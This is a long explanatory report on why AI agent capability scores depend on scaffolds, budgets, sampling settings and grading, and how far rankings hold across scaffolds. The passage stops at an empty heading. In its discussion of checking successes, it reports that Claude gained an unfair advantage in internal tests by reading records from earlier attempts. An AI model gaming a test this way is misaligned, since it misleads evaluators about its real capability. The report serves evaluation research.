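# Extrapolating AI capability evaluations beyond the conditions tested

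## What does a capability score depend on?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a fixed set of tasks, such as bugs to fix or questions to answer, and scores the results, usually as the percentage of tasks the model got right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Companies use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help with something dangerous, like a cyberattack.

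Most people who read a capability score want to know how the model will perform under conditions the test didn't cover. A company wants to know how well the model will fix the company's own bugs with the company's own software. A regulator wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the same model, or what next year's version will be able to do. They have to extrapolate from the test result to these other conditions. Whether that is justified depends on how much of the score came from the model and how much came from the test conditions, which is easiest to see by following a single task.

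### From prompt to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a typical task in which the model has to fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run programs. This software, the scaffold (many papers call it a harness), gives the model tools, manages its memory and turns its output into actions. One model together with one scaffold makes a system, and Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating both.

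Many scaffolds build on a simple loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*. At step t the model receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ. Its choice depends on the context, which is everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the context and prompts the model for the next step. ReAct's new idea was to let the model write thoughts as well. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context and so affects later steps. The set of possible actions grows from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language.

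In the login bug example, the loop might start with the model reading the task and writing a thought, such as "The code probably skips the password check when the field is empty." The model then requests the authentication file, and the scaffold pastes it into the context. The model edits a line, runs the program's tests, gets an error, edits again and submits. A grader then tries to log in with an empty password and with a null one, and the model passes if the program rejects both. The full record of the attempt is called a trajectory.

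Before running a test, the evaluator has to make many decisions, some of them about the scaffold. Yao and colleagues, who tested their loop on questions about Wikipedia articles, gave the model a deliberately weak search tool that returned only the first five sentences of a page, to force it to reason about what to look up. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the evaluator also has to decide how the scaffold handles older text. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a ReAct-style scaffold that replaced older steps with a summary once the context passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the summary leaves out a detail, the model has to find it again. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also had to decide what feedback to give. They ran every task in their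 main experiment under two conditions, one where the model learned after each submission whether it was right and one where it learned only that the scaffold had saved its answer.

A score also depends on the limits an evaluator sets. The token budget is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write in one trajectory. Other evaluators cap the number of turns or the elapsed time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the effect of hardware limits by running one Claude model with one scaffold on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and varying only the processor and memory limits. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes, and the score barely changed. Beyond that,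 the model could install large packages and run heavy programs that the tighter limits had killed, which made the test easier.

Sampling settings control how outputs are drawn from a model and used. Temperature sets how much chance enters into each next token, and reasoning effort sets how much the model works through before it answers. The evaluator also picks the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among the answers. These settings are not standardized. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and finds default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The differences may not matter much on a test this simple. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one open model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which chance could explain with so few questions.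 It is worse when a setting never reaches the model. One hosting company did not correctly receive the reasoning-effort setting from the service that passed on the requests, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

The scoring rule comes last, and it can undo everything before it. A grader in one research benchmark wanted 96.124991… and rejected 96.12.

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out a model's abilities, such as prompting, building tools and fine-tuning (a little further training). UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds more elaborate methods, like having several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Small details of elicitation can affect the results. ReAct prompts originally contained a few worked examples, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced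 most of the benefit to how closely those examples resembled the test problem. Even swapping in synonyms changed the results. Knowing that an evaluation used ReAct is therefore not enough to know exactly what help the model had.

### A published number is one point

All of this fits into one expression:

S(model, scaffold, budget, sampling, elicitation; tasks)

S is the average score a system would get on the tasks if the evaluator ran them many times with every setting fixed. The scaffold includes tools, memory handling and feedback, the budget includes time and machine limits, and the tasks include the scoring rule. The boundaries between categories are a bit arbitrary. For example, a prompt that urges the model to check its work could count as scaffold or as elicitation. But where a choice is counted matters little as long as it is counted somewhere.

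A published score estimates S at one point. The original ReAct experiments show how much S can vary between points. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It answered 25.7% correctly when it could search but not write out its reasoning, 27.4% when it could do both (the full ReAct loop), and 29.4% when it reasoned without searching. Taking the majority answer from 21 samples of reasoning without search gave 33.4%, and ReAct with that majority vote as a fallback gave 35.1%. PaLM-540B therefore has no single score on these questions.

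Current evaluations sit at widely scattered points. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) studies how agents fail when they use tools, *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers everyday workflows, and *PLE* (2026) is an exam in physical engineering. Their settings have little in common with each other or with those of McFadyen and colleagues:

| Evaluation | Scaffolds | Limit per attempt | Main sampling setting | Attempts per task |
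|---|---|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues, main experiment | one ReAct-style loop | 5 to 30 million tokens | high reasoning effort | 5 with feedback, 5 without |
| *From Evidence to Action* | each model family's own, plus a shared ReAct loop | 600 seconds | temperature 0.6 for three model families, provider defaults for GPT and Claude | 3 |
| *Harness-Bench* | seven | 150 turns | temperature 1.0 | 1 |
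| *PLE* | eight | 6 hours | highest reasoning effort available | 3 |

Settings interact, so people can't correct a score for a different setup by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each setting. *A^2E* (2026) compares nine scaffolds and finds that on DeepSearchQA, a test of online research, their success rates were fairly close but their token use differed almost tenfold. A tight token budget would cut off the scaffolds that use the most tokens without affecting those that use the fewest, so the success rates are probably close only when the budget is generous.

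Some evaluators now rank models together with the setup used to run them. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of 230 financial questions, compares 18 "agent configurations", each made up of a model, a scaffold and a level of reasoning effort. Most published scores come with much less detail about the setup. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they used, and found that 42 gave no token budget and 34 didn't make clear how many times the model had tried each task.

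### Three ways to extend a result

The target conditions are the setup or use that someone cares about. For example, a software company may read that a model fixed 60% of the bugs in a test. It may want to run the same model on the same tasks, but in its own scaffold and with a smaller budget. It may want to guess what a larger or later model will score. Or it may want to give the model its real bug reports, which changes the tasks and usually the scaffold, the budget and everything else.

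Extrapolating to a smaller budget takes different evidence from extrapolating from test bugs to real ones. More runs with other budgets provide some evidence for the first, but they don't show whether the test bugs resemble real ones. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its test tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work because they are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Formal guidance doesn't help much yet. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

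An estimate's reliability also depends on its distance from the tested conditions. Interpolation means estimating a value between tested points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Interpolating between token budgets can be very safe. McFadyen and colleagues credit a trajectory with its best result so far, so their curve of success against tokens can never fall. If a model solves 30% of the tasks within 1 million tokens and 50% within 10 million, its score at 3 million must be between 30% and 50%. At 100 million tokens, the score is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. These guarantees depend on the scoring rule, because the curve can fall if the evaluator counts the last answer, as a real user might. On HealthBench, a medical test, models reached correct answers and then made them worse.

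Scaffolds have no natural order, so no coding product lies between two others the way 3 million lies between 1 million and 10 million. Applying a result to an untested scaffold is therefore always extrapolation of a sort, however many others the evaluator tried.

The usual remedy is to hold the settings fixed. *From Evidence to Action* keeps each model's sampling settings the same across both scaffolds, so a difference between the scaffolds can't come from a change in temperature. This is good practice and makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold under other settings. For example, model A might beat model B by 40% to 35% when each has 1 million tokens, but lose by 60% to 45% when each has 10 million. Someone who plans to use 10 million tokens but saw only the first comparison would pick the wrong model.

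Fixed settings also suit only one of the questions people ask. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. METR leans towards the second approach. It uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then runs every test task six times. The two approaches have different estimands, the statistical term for the exact quantity a claim is about. A lot of confusion over scores seems to come from measuring one estimand and quoting it as the other.

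### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model fails to fix the login bug, it may lack the ability, but the scaffold may also have cut off the instructions, or the budget may have run out a step too early. Let C be the set of all setups that somebody could realistically use. A model can do a task if its score S reaches some threshold in at least one setup in C, so one successful test is enough to show that it can. To show that it cannot, we would have to establish that S stays below the threshold in every setup in C. A test covers only one setup, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score in C.

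Failures caused by the setup are common. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of ReAct answers that had been marked wrong and found that 29% were correct but didn't exactly match the official label. In another 23%, the weak search tool had returned nothing useful, though a better query might have helped. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, the benchmark that marked 96.12 wrong. It scored 95% after a researcher found the grading faults and moved it to a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects, but most of the original failures had little to do with what the model could do.

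Evaluators can sort failures instead of just counting them. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples include a truncated prompt, a wrong token limit, a refusal that light fine-tuning would remove, and a model that submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left. METR tells evaluators to fix these problems and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, still counts as a failure if honest efforts on practice tasks haven't fixed it. The two categories are hard to separate, and METR described them as reasoned guesses that it had not tested. Some "real" failures might also disappear with a scaffold that nobody has built yet.

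Anthropic has a blunter rule that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken. This rule is useful for finding bugs, but relying on it to interpret a test of dangerous abilities would be a serious mistake, because the evaluator could explain away every zero. A better safeguard, which Anthropic also recommends, is a reference solution that passes the grader. This shows that the task is solvable, so a score of zero is then some evidence that the model lacks the ability.

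Successes need checking as well. A model may have memorised the answer in training, and in some of Anthropic's internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier attempts. Even a real success depends on the test conditions. If a model found the answer on its twelfth submission because the scaffold flagged each wrong one, the result shows what the model can do with a reliable checker, which many users won't have. An evaluator can settle most of these doubts by reading the trajectory, but it doesn't show what the model would have done in a setup that nobody tried.

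Claims of inability are the hardest to support because a weak test setup can understate what a model can do, yet safety decisions often rest on them. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out a serious cyberattack. But attackers don't have to use the evaluator's scaffold or stay within the evaluator's budget. METR notes that many users will try many approaches, and that someone who steals a model can also fine-tune it. Understating a model's skill may lead a company to buy the wrong product or, if the skill is breaking into networks, lead the developer to release the model with too few safeguards.

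## How much does the scaffold change the score?

Evaluators measure a scaffold's effect by running the same model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds and comparing the scores. Published differences range from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of real software bugs. Those results come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents.

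Many of these comparisons are loose. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores on the SWE-bench family of bug-fixing tests and finds GPT-4o anywhere from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the scaffold. But the figures come from different sources, which may also have used different settings. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, shows what a stricter comparison involves. When it swaps scaffolds, it keeps the tasks, the model version, the serving software, the context window, the time limit and the random seeds the same. Each scaffold keeps its own prompts, tool formats, and rules for retrying and stopping, since these are part of what it is comparing. The study then splits the variation in scores into four parts, which we can write as:

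score = average + model effect + scaffold effect + (model × scaffold) + rerun variation

The model × scaffold part is included because a scaffold may suit one model better than another. Rerun variation is the change in score when an evaluator runs the same system again without changing anything. Few comparisons measure it.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) measured the scaffold's effect for coding agents. On the 45 tasks where its researchers most expected the scaffold to matter, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. The tasks that only one scaffold solved differed from one run to the next. On a larger pool of tasks, two scaffolds running the same model scored within 5 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons.

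On a small test, chance alone can separate two runs of the same scaffold by several points. Suppose rerunning a test of n tasks changes the outcome on a share d of them, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √(d/n), which is about 5 percentage points when d = 0.13 and n = 45. A 5-point gap between two scaffolds on a test of this size is therefore very weak evidence that one is better if each ran only once.

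### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons of scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistant work with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace, an independent researcher, used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 planned runs.

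One scaffold was the standard ReAct loop. In another, planner-actor-rater, the model writes a short plan, carries it out with tools, then checks the answer and either accepts it or asks for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a detailed plan without using any tools, then gets a fresh prompt with instructions to follow it.

The table gives the share of Level 2 attempts that each model got right. A software fault ended some of the Claude runs early. The main figures count those runs as failures, and the figures in parentheses leave them out.

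| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The study's headline result is the 28-point gap between 56% and 84% for Opus. Most of the other gaps were smaller. At Level 1, excluding the faulty runs, the best and worst scaffolds were 3 points apart for Opus, 4 for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Gemini, but 13 for Sonnet and 25 for Haiku. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap at Level 2 could be chance, because the highest of three scores will usually exceed the lowest even if the scaffolds are equally good. When Starace compared GPT-5.5's scaffolds two at a time, there were no statistically significant differences.

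The 28-point gap depends heavily on how one counts the runs hit by a software fault. Partway through the study, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that Anthropic's programming library couldn't read. The fault hit 314 runs, all in the two planning scaffolds and none in ReAct. For Opus at Level 2, it hit 43 of the 258 planner-actor-rater runs. If all 43 would have failed, the gap is 14 points, and if all would have succeeded, it is 31. Leaving them out gives 28, but this assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. They may have been harder than average, because the fault struck after the software had cleared earlier web pages from the context, which happens in long runs.

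The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The planning scaffolds shared a set of tools, so comparing them with each other better isolates the effect of the loop. Without the faulty runs, their scores differed by 1 point for Opus at Level 2. The difference was about 4 points for Sonnet and GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku.

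This matters for the study's most surprising claim. Starace had predicted, before collecting data, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, and tested this with a regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = scaffold + model + (scaffold × model) + level + question

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The scaffold × model term clearly improved the fit (p-value < 0.0001), so the effect of the scaffold differs between models. Starace rejected the prediction because Opus, the strongest Claude model, gained the most from the planning scaffolds. But that gain is measured against ReAct, which has different tools, and it is the largest only when faulty runs are excluded. If faulty runs count as failures, Haiku has the widest gap at Level 2 (20 points), followed by Gemini (17). Between the two scaffolds with equal tools, Haiku, the weakest model, is the most sensitive whether faulty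 runs are excluded or counted as failures. The data therefore don't show that sensitivity grows with ability, though they don't show a steady decline either, since Gemini was more sensitive than Sonnet.

Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to save money, although the original plan was to leave it on. A model that can't reason privately before it acts might benefit more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan. The gaps could therefore be smaller with reasoning on, but nobody has tested this.

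### Coding scaffolds are often close

Companies put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, METR used its time-horizon tasks to test whether these scaffolds beat the simpler ones that evaluators use. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe. Triframe is METR's own scaffold, in which copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold then runs the highest-rated one.

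METR then used bootstrapping, resampling its data thousands of times to simulate repeats of the experiment. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of these samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe looked better if anything, but neither difference was statistically significant.

This result can't rule out a modest difference, but METR did check some obvious ways the comparison might have been unfair. It rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. It also worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, so it raised the token limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. METR tested Codex with the general GPT-5 model, though, and GPT-5-Codex, the version made for coding, might do better there.

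METR's preliminary runs also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. On GAIA, the Claude models gained the most from a scaffold loosely based on Triframe, while GPT-5.5 hardly gained at all. The two comparisons used different models and tasks, and a finding about which scaffold suits which company's models doesn't carry over easily between them.

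Scaffolds that produce similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points (at most four tasks), and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. In OpenCode, for example, runs tended to idle until time ran out.

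### Two large swings

The previous section mentioned that Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that switching from their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading and removing one impossible task accounted for the rest. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 33% with a third scaffold, built for general use.

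The other Claude models changed much less:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Each of these scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard comes from a single run. If reruns on CORE-Bench vary about as much as they did on the 45 hard coding tasks, chance could explain the 9-point drop for Opus 4.1, but not the 36-point rise for Opus 4.5. The better scaffold was also cheaper, at $87 for the whole test compared with $169.

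The other large swing comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in ARC Prize's *Results*, using a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% on the standard scaffold and 99.9% on the adapted one. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories. The gap between the scaffolds was about 36 points at maximum reasoning effort (62.7% against 98.6%) and about 80 points at low effort (17.5% against 98.0%).

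### Why the sizes differ

Context handling is the explanation with the most direct evidence. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the games. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

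OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so we don't know how much each contributed. It also had an obvious interest in a higher score, but later GPT-6 Astra results from ARC Prize, which has no such interest, support the same conclusion. The two organisations disagreed mainly about what the test should measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels, which seems like the right solution.

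Tools could also explain why scores differ between scaffolds. On GAIA, Opus did far better in the two scaffolds with a search tool than in the one with a browser. But those two scaffolds also made the model write a plan first, so either the tools or the planning could be responsible. Running ReAct with the search tool would help separate the two effects, but Starace didn't do this.

A model may also do better in its maker's scaffold because the maker trained it in that scaffold. The CORE-Bench team suggests this may partly explain Opus 4.5's jump in score. It also suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered a stronger one. The team tested neither idea. Sonnet 4 already gained 14 points from Claude Code, so if training is the reason, that training probably began before the 4.5 models.

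Other results suggest that a maker's scaffold often brings little advantage. METR detected none. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 long AI research tasks, using Claude Code, each model's native scaffold and the open-source OpenCode. For each model, the best of three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. On the average of three attempts, Kimi's native scaffold beat Claude Code by 0.055, but OpenCode, which isn't built for any particular model, beat it by 0.046. None of these studies isolates the effect of training. That would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in whether they were trained in the scaffold, which only the developers are well placed to do.

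Longer tasks give a scaffold more chances to lose something the model needs. This fits ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to remember what it learned many moves ago. It also fits Opus on GAIA, where the gap was much larger at Level 2 than at Level 1, although Level 2 questions are also harder in other ways. But length alone can't be enough to produce a large gap, because the research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* were long and the differences were small. My best guess is that length matters mainly when one of the scaffolds handles memory badly. None of these studies varied task length while keeping difficulty the same.

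Finally, companies write the prompts in commercial scaffolds for users who check in on the work, but most tests run without a user. METR saw signs of this mismatch in the trajectories. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report and an offer to do more, even though there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its to-do list after the plan had turned out to be poor, and submitted the weak result instead of starting again. METR thinks that prompts telling the model not to give up early could improve these scores moderately, but it hasn't tested this.

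## Do rankings hold when the scaffold changes?

People often use scores only to rank models, so they may not mind if a new scaffold changes the scores as long as the order stays the same. The evidence on whether it does looks contradictory at first. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that rankings held up well under new scaffolds even where scores didn't. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed many of the same results and found that a new scaffold can easily reorder the models.

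### Ranking a new system from part of a test

Ndzomga tested whether part of a benchmark could rank systems as well as the whole, which would make evaluations cheaper. A run on the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini costs a median of $163, and one run on GAIA cost $2,829. Ndzomga collected task-by-task results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 101 systems in 23 scaffolds, while the other seven benchmarks, which came from HAL, had only two scaffolds each.

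To test prediction on new scaffolds, Ndzomga removed every system that used one particular scaffold and used the remaining systems' results to choose which tasks to keep. The best rule kept tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70%, because tasks that nearly every system passes or fails do little to distinguish better systems from worse ones. Ndzomga then fitted a regression on the remaining systems to predict a system's full score from its results on the chosen tasks, applied it to the removed systems' results on those tasks, and compared the predictions with their actual scores. The procedure was then repeated with another scaffold removed.

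Ndzomga judged the predicted order with Spearman's ρ, which replaces each score with its rank and measures the correlation between the two sets of ranks. With n systems and no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a system's predicted and actual rank. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For the scores themselves, Ndzomga used R²:

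R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Guessing the average score for every system gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative value. Suppose three systems score 30%, 40% and 50%, and the predictions are 50%, 60% and 70%. The predicted order is correct, so ρ is 1, but R² is −5.

Something similar happened in the real data. When Ndzomga removed one system at a time, ρ was 0.95 and R² was 0.90. Removing whole scaffolds lowered ρ only to 0.92 but lowered R² to 0.65. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, R² was negative even though ρ stayed above 0.90. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.80, so the predictions put 90% of pairs in the right order.

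These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because they come from whichever way of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, ρ was 0.87 and R² was 0.50. The figures also leave out USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, because all but one of its systems shared a scaffold. Some of the agreement is automatic, since the chosen tasks count towards the full score. On Terminal-Bench, they made up 39 of the 89 tasks.

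Ndzomga's explanation for the gap between ranks and scores is that a new scaffold roughly stretches and shifts the scale:

full score in the new scaffold ≈ α × (score on the chosen tasks) + β + error

The ranking stays the same if α is positive and the errors are small compared with the gaps between systems. Predicting the scores also requires the right values of α and β, and results from the old scaffolds may not be enough to estimate them.

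### Reliability of a model ranking

Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed for measurements of people. Researchers use it to split the variation in scores by source and determine which sources matter for a particular claim. Here, the models are like students, and the scaffolds are like examiners who all mark the same students. A strict examiner lowers everyone's mark without changing the ranking, but an examiner who likes one student's style can change the ranking.

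The researchers fitted a statistical model to 29,923 attempts from HAL, covering nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models. They counted each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. For each benchmark, with p as the chance of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

Suppose an evaluator runs every model on the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds, then ranks the models by their averages. A hard task lowers every model equally, and so does a poor scaffold, so neither affects the order. Four sources of variation do:

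- V(model) is the variance of the lasting differences between models, which the ranking is supposed to capture.
- V(task × model) arises because some tasks suit some models. Averaging over t tasks divides it by t.
- V(model × scaffold) arises because some scaffolds suit some models. Averaging over s scaffolds divides it by s.
- V(residual) is chance, plus anything peculiar to one combination of task, model and scaffold. Averaging over all the runs divides it by t × s.

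The reliability of the model ranking is the first source's share of the total:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(task × model)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(residual)/(t × s)]

An invented example shows how this works. Let V(model) be 1, V(task × model) 1 and V(model × scaffold) 0.5. The residual variance is 3.29 (π²/3), a value that follows from working with log(p / (1 − p)). With 50 tasks and one scaffold:

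1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.066) = 0.63

With unlimited tasks, the second and fourth terms vanish, but reliability rises only to 1/1.5 = 0.67. With 50 tasks and four scaffolds, reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.125 + 0.016) = 0.86. Adding three scaffolds therefore raises reliability much more than adding any number of tasks.

We can convert these values into the chance that the ranking puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. If the effects follow a normal distribution, that chance is ½ + arcsin(√reliability)/π. A reliability of 0 gives 50%, and the three values in the example give 79%, 80% and 88%.

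### Ranking systems and ranking models

Someone who wants to choose a finished product needs a ranking of systems. A scaffold that suits its model is then a real advantage of the product, so the scaffold and model × scaffold variances move into the signal:

system reliability = [V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(model × scaffold)] / [the same three + (V(task × model) + V(task × scaffold) + V(residual))/t]

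Only the choice of tasks and chance now count as noise. If we add a scaffold variance of 0.5 and a task × scaffold variance of 1 to the example, a 50-task test has a reliability of 0.95 for systems, compared with 0.63 for models when the same test was run in one scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues found gaps like this throughout HAL:

| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
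|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

System reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994, and model reliability from 0.148 to 0.841. At 0.148, the ranking would put a random pair of models in the right order only about 63% of the time. Using unlimited tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1 on every benchmark.

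The researchers also estimated how similar the model rankings would be under two scaffolds given the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the two scaffolds' rankings might be almost unrelated or agree moderately well. HAL also usually pairs a general scaffold with one built for the benchmark. Rankings from two similar coding products would probably agree more.

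Reliability also depends on which models are in the comparison. Many recent models are about equally good, which makes V(model) small and the reliability low, however good the test is. CORE-Bench Hard had the highest reliability partly because its scores cover the widest range.

Some differences between models do persist when conditions change. Hardy and colleagues combined all the benchmarks to estimate each model's general ability, after allowing for tasks and scaffolds, and compared the resulting ranking with four outside benchmarks. Kendall's τ averaged 0.79, against 0.46 when models were ranked by a simple average of their HAL scores. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

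### Why the two studies don't conflict

Ndzomga's method ranks a new system using that system's own results on part of the test. Those results already reflect any tendency of the new scaffold to suit one model and hinder another, so the method only has to extrapolate from some tasks to the rest. By contrast, model reliability, as Hardy and colleagues use the term, concerns rankings meant to hold in scaffolds where nobody has run the models.

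Suppose model A beats model B by 60% to 50% in scaffold X but loses by 45% to 55% in scaffold Y. Ndzomga's method would run both models in Y on perhaps 40 of 100 tasks, find B ahead, and rank all four systems (model-scaffold pairs) correctly. Its rank correlation for systems would be high even though the models' order reversed between scaffolds. Someone who had seen only the results from X would still pick A for Y.

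Ndzomga's result is therefore close to Hardy and colleagues' *system* reliability, which is also above 0.9. On Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga could rank systems in a new scaffold with a correlation of about 0.91, while Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of the model ranking at 0.148. Both can be right, because the first figure is for systems and the second is for models. Ndzomga's high correlations are no reason to assume that a leaderboard's best model will also be best in a company's own scaffold.

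The studies agree that scores carry over less well than ranks. Hardy and colleagues calculated a separate reliability for scores, counting a hard set of tasks or a poor scaffold as error even if it affects every model equally. This reliability was lower than the ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks, and near zero on several. This is a problem for any rule that depends on whether a model's score passes a fixed threshold.

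### Rankings in several scaffolds

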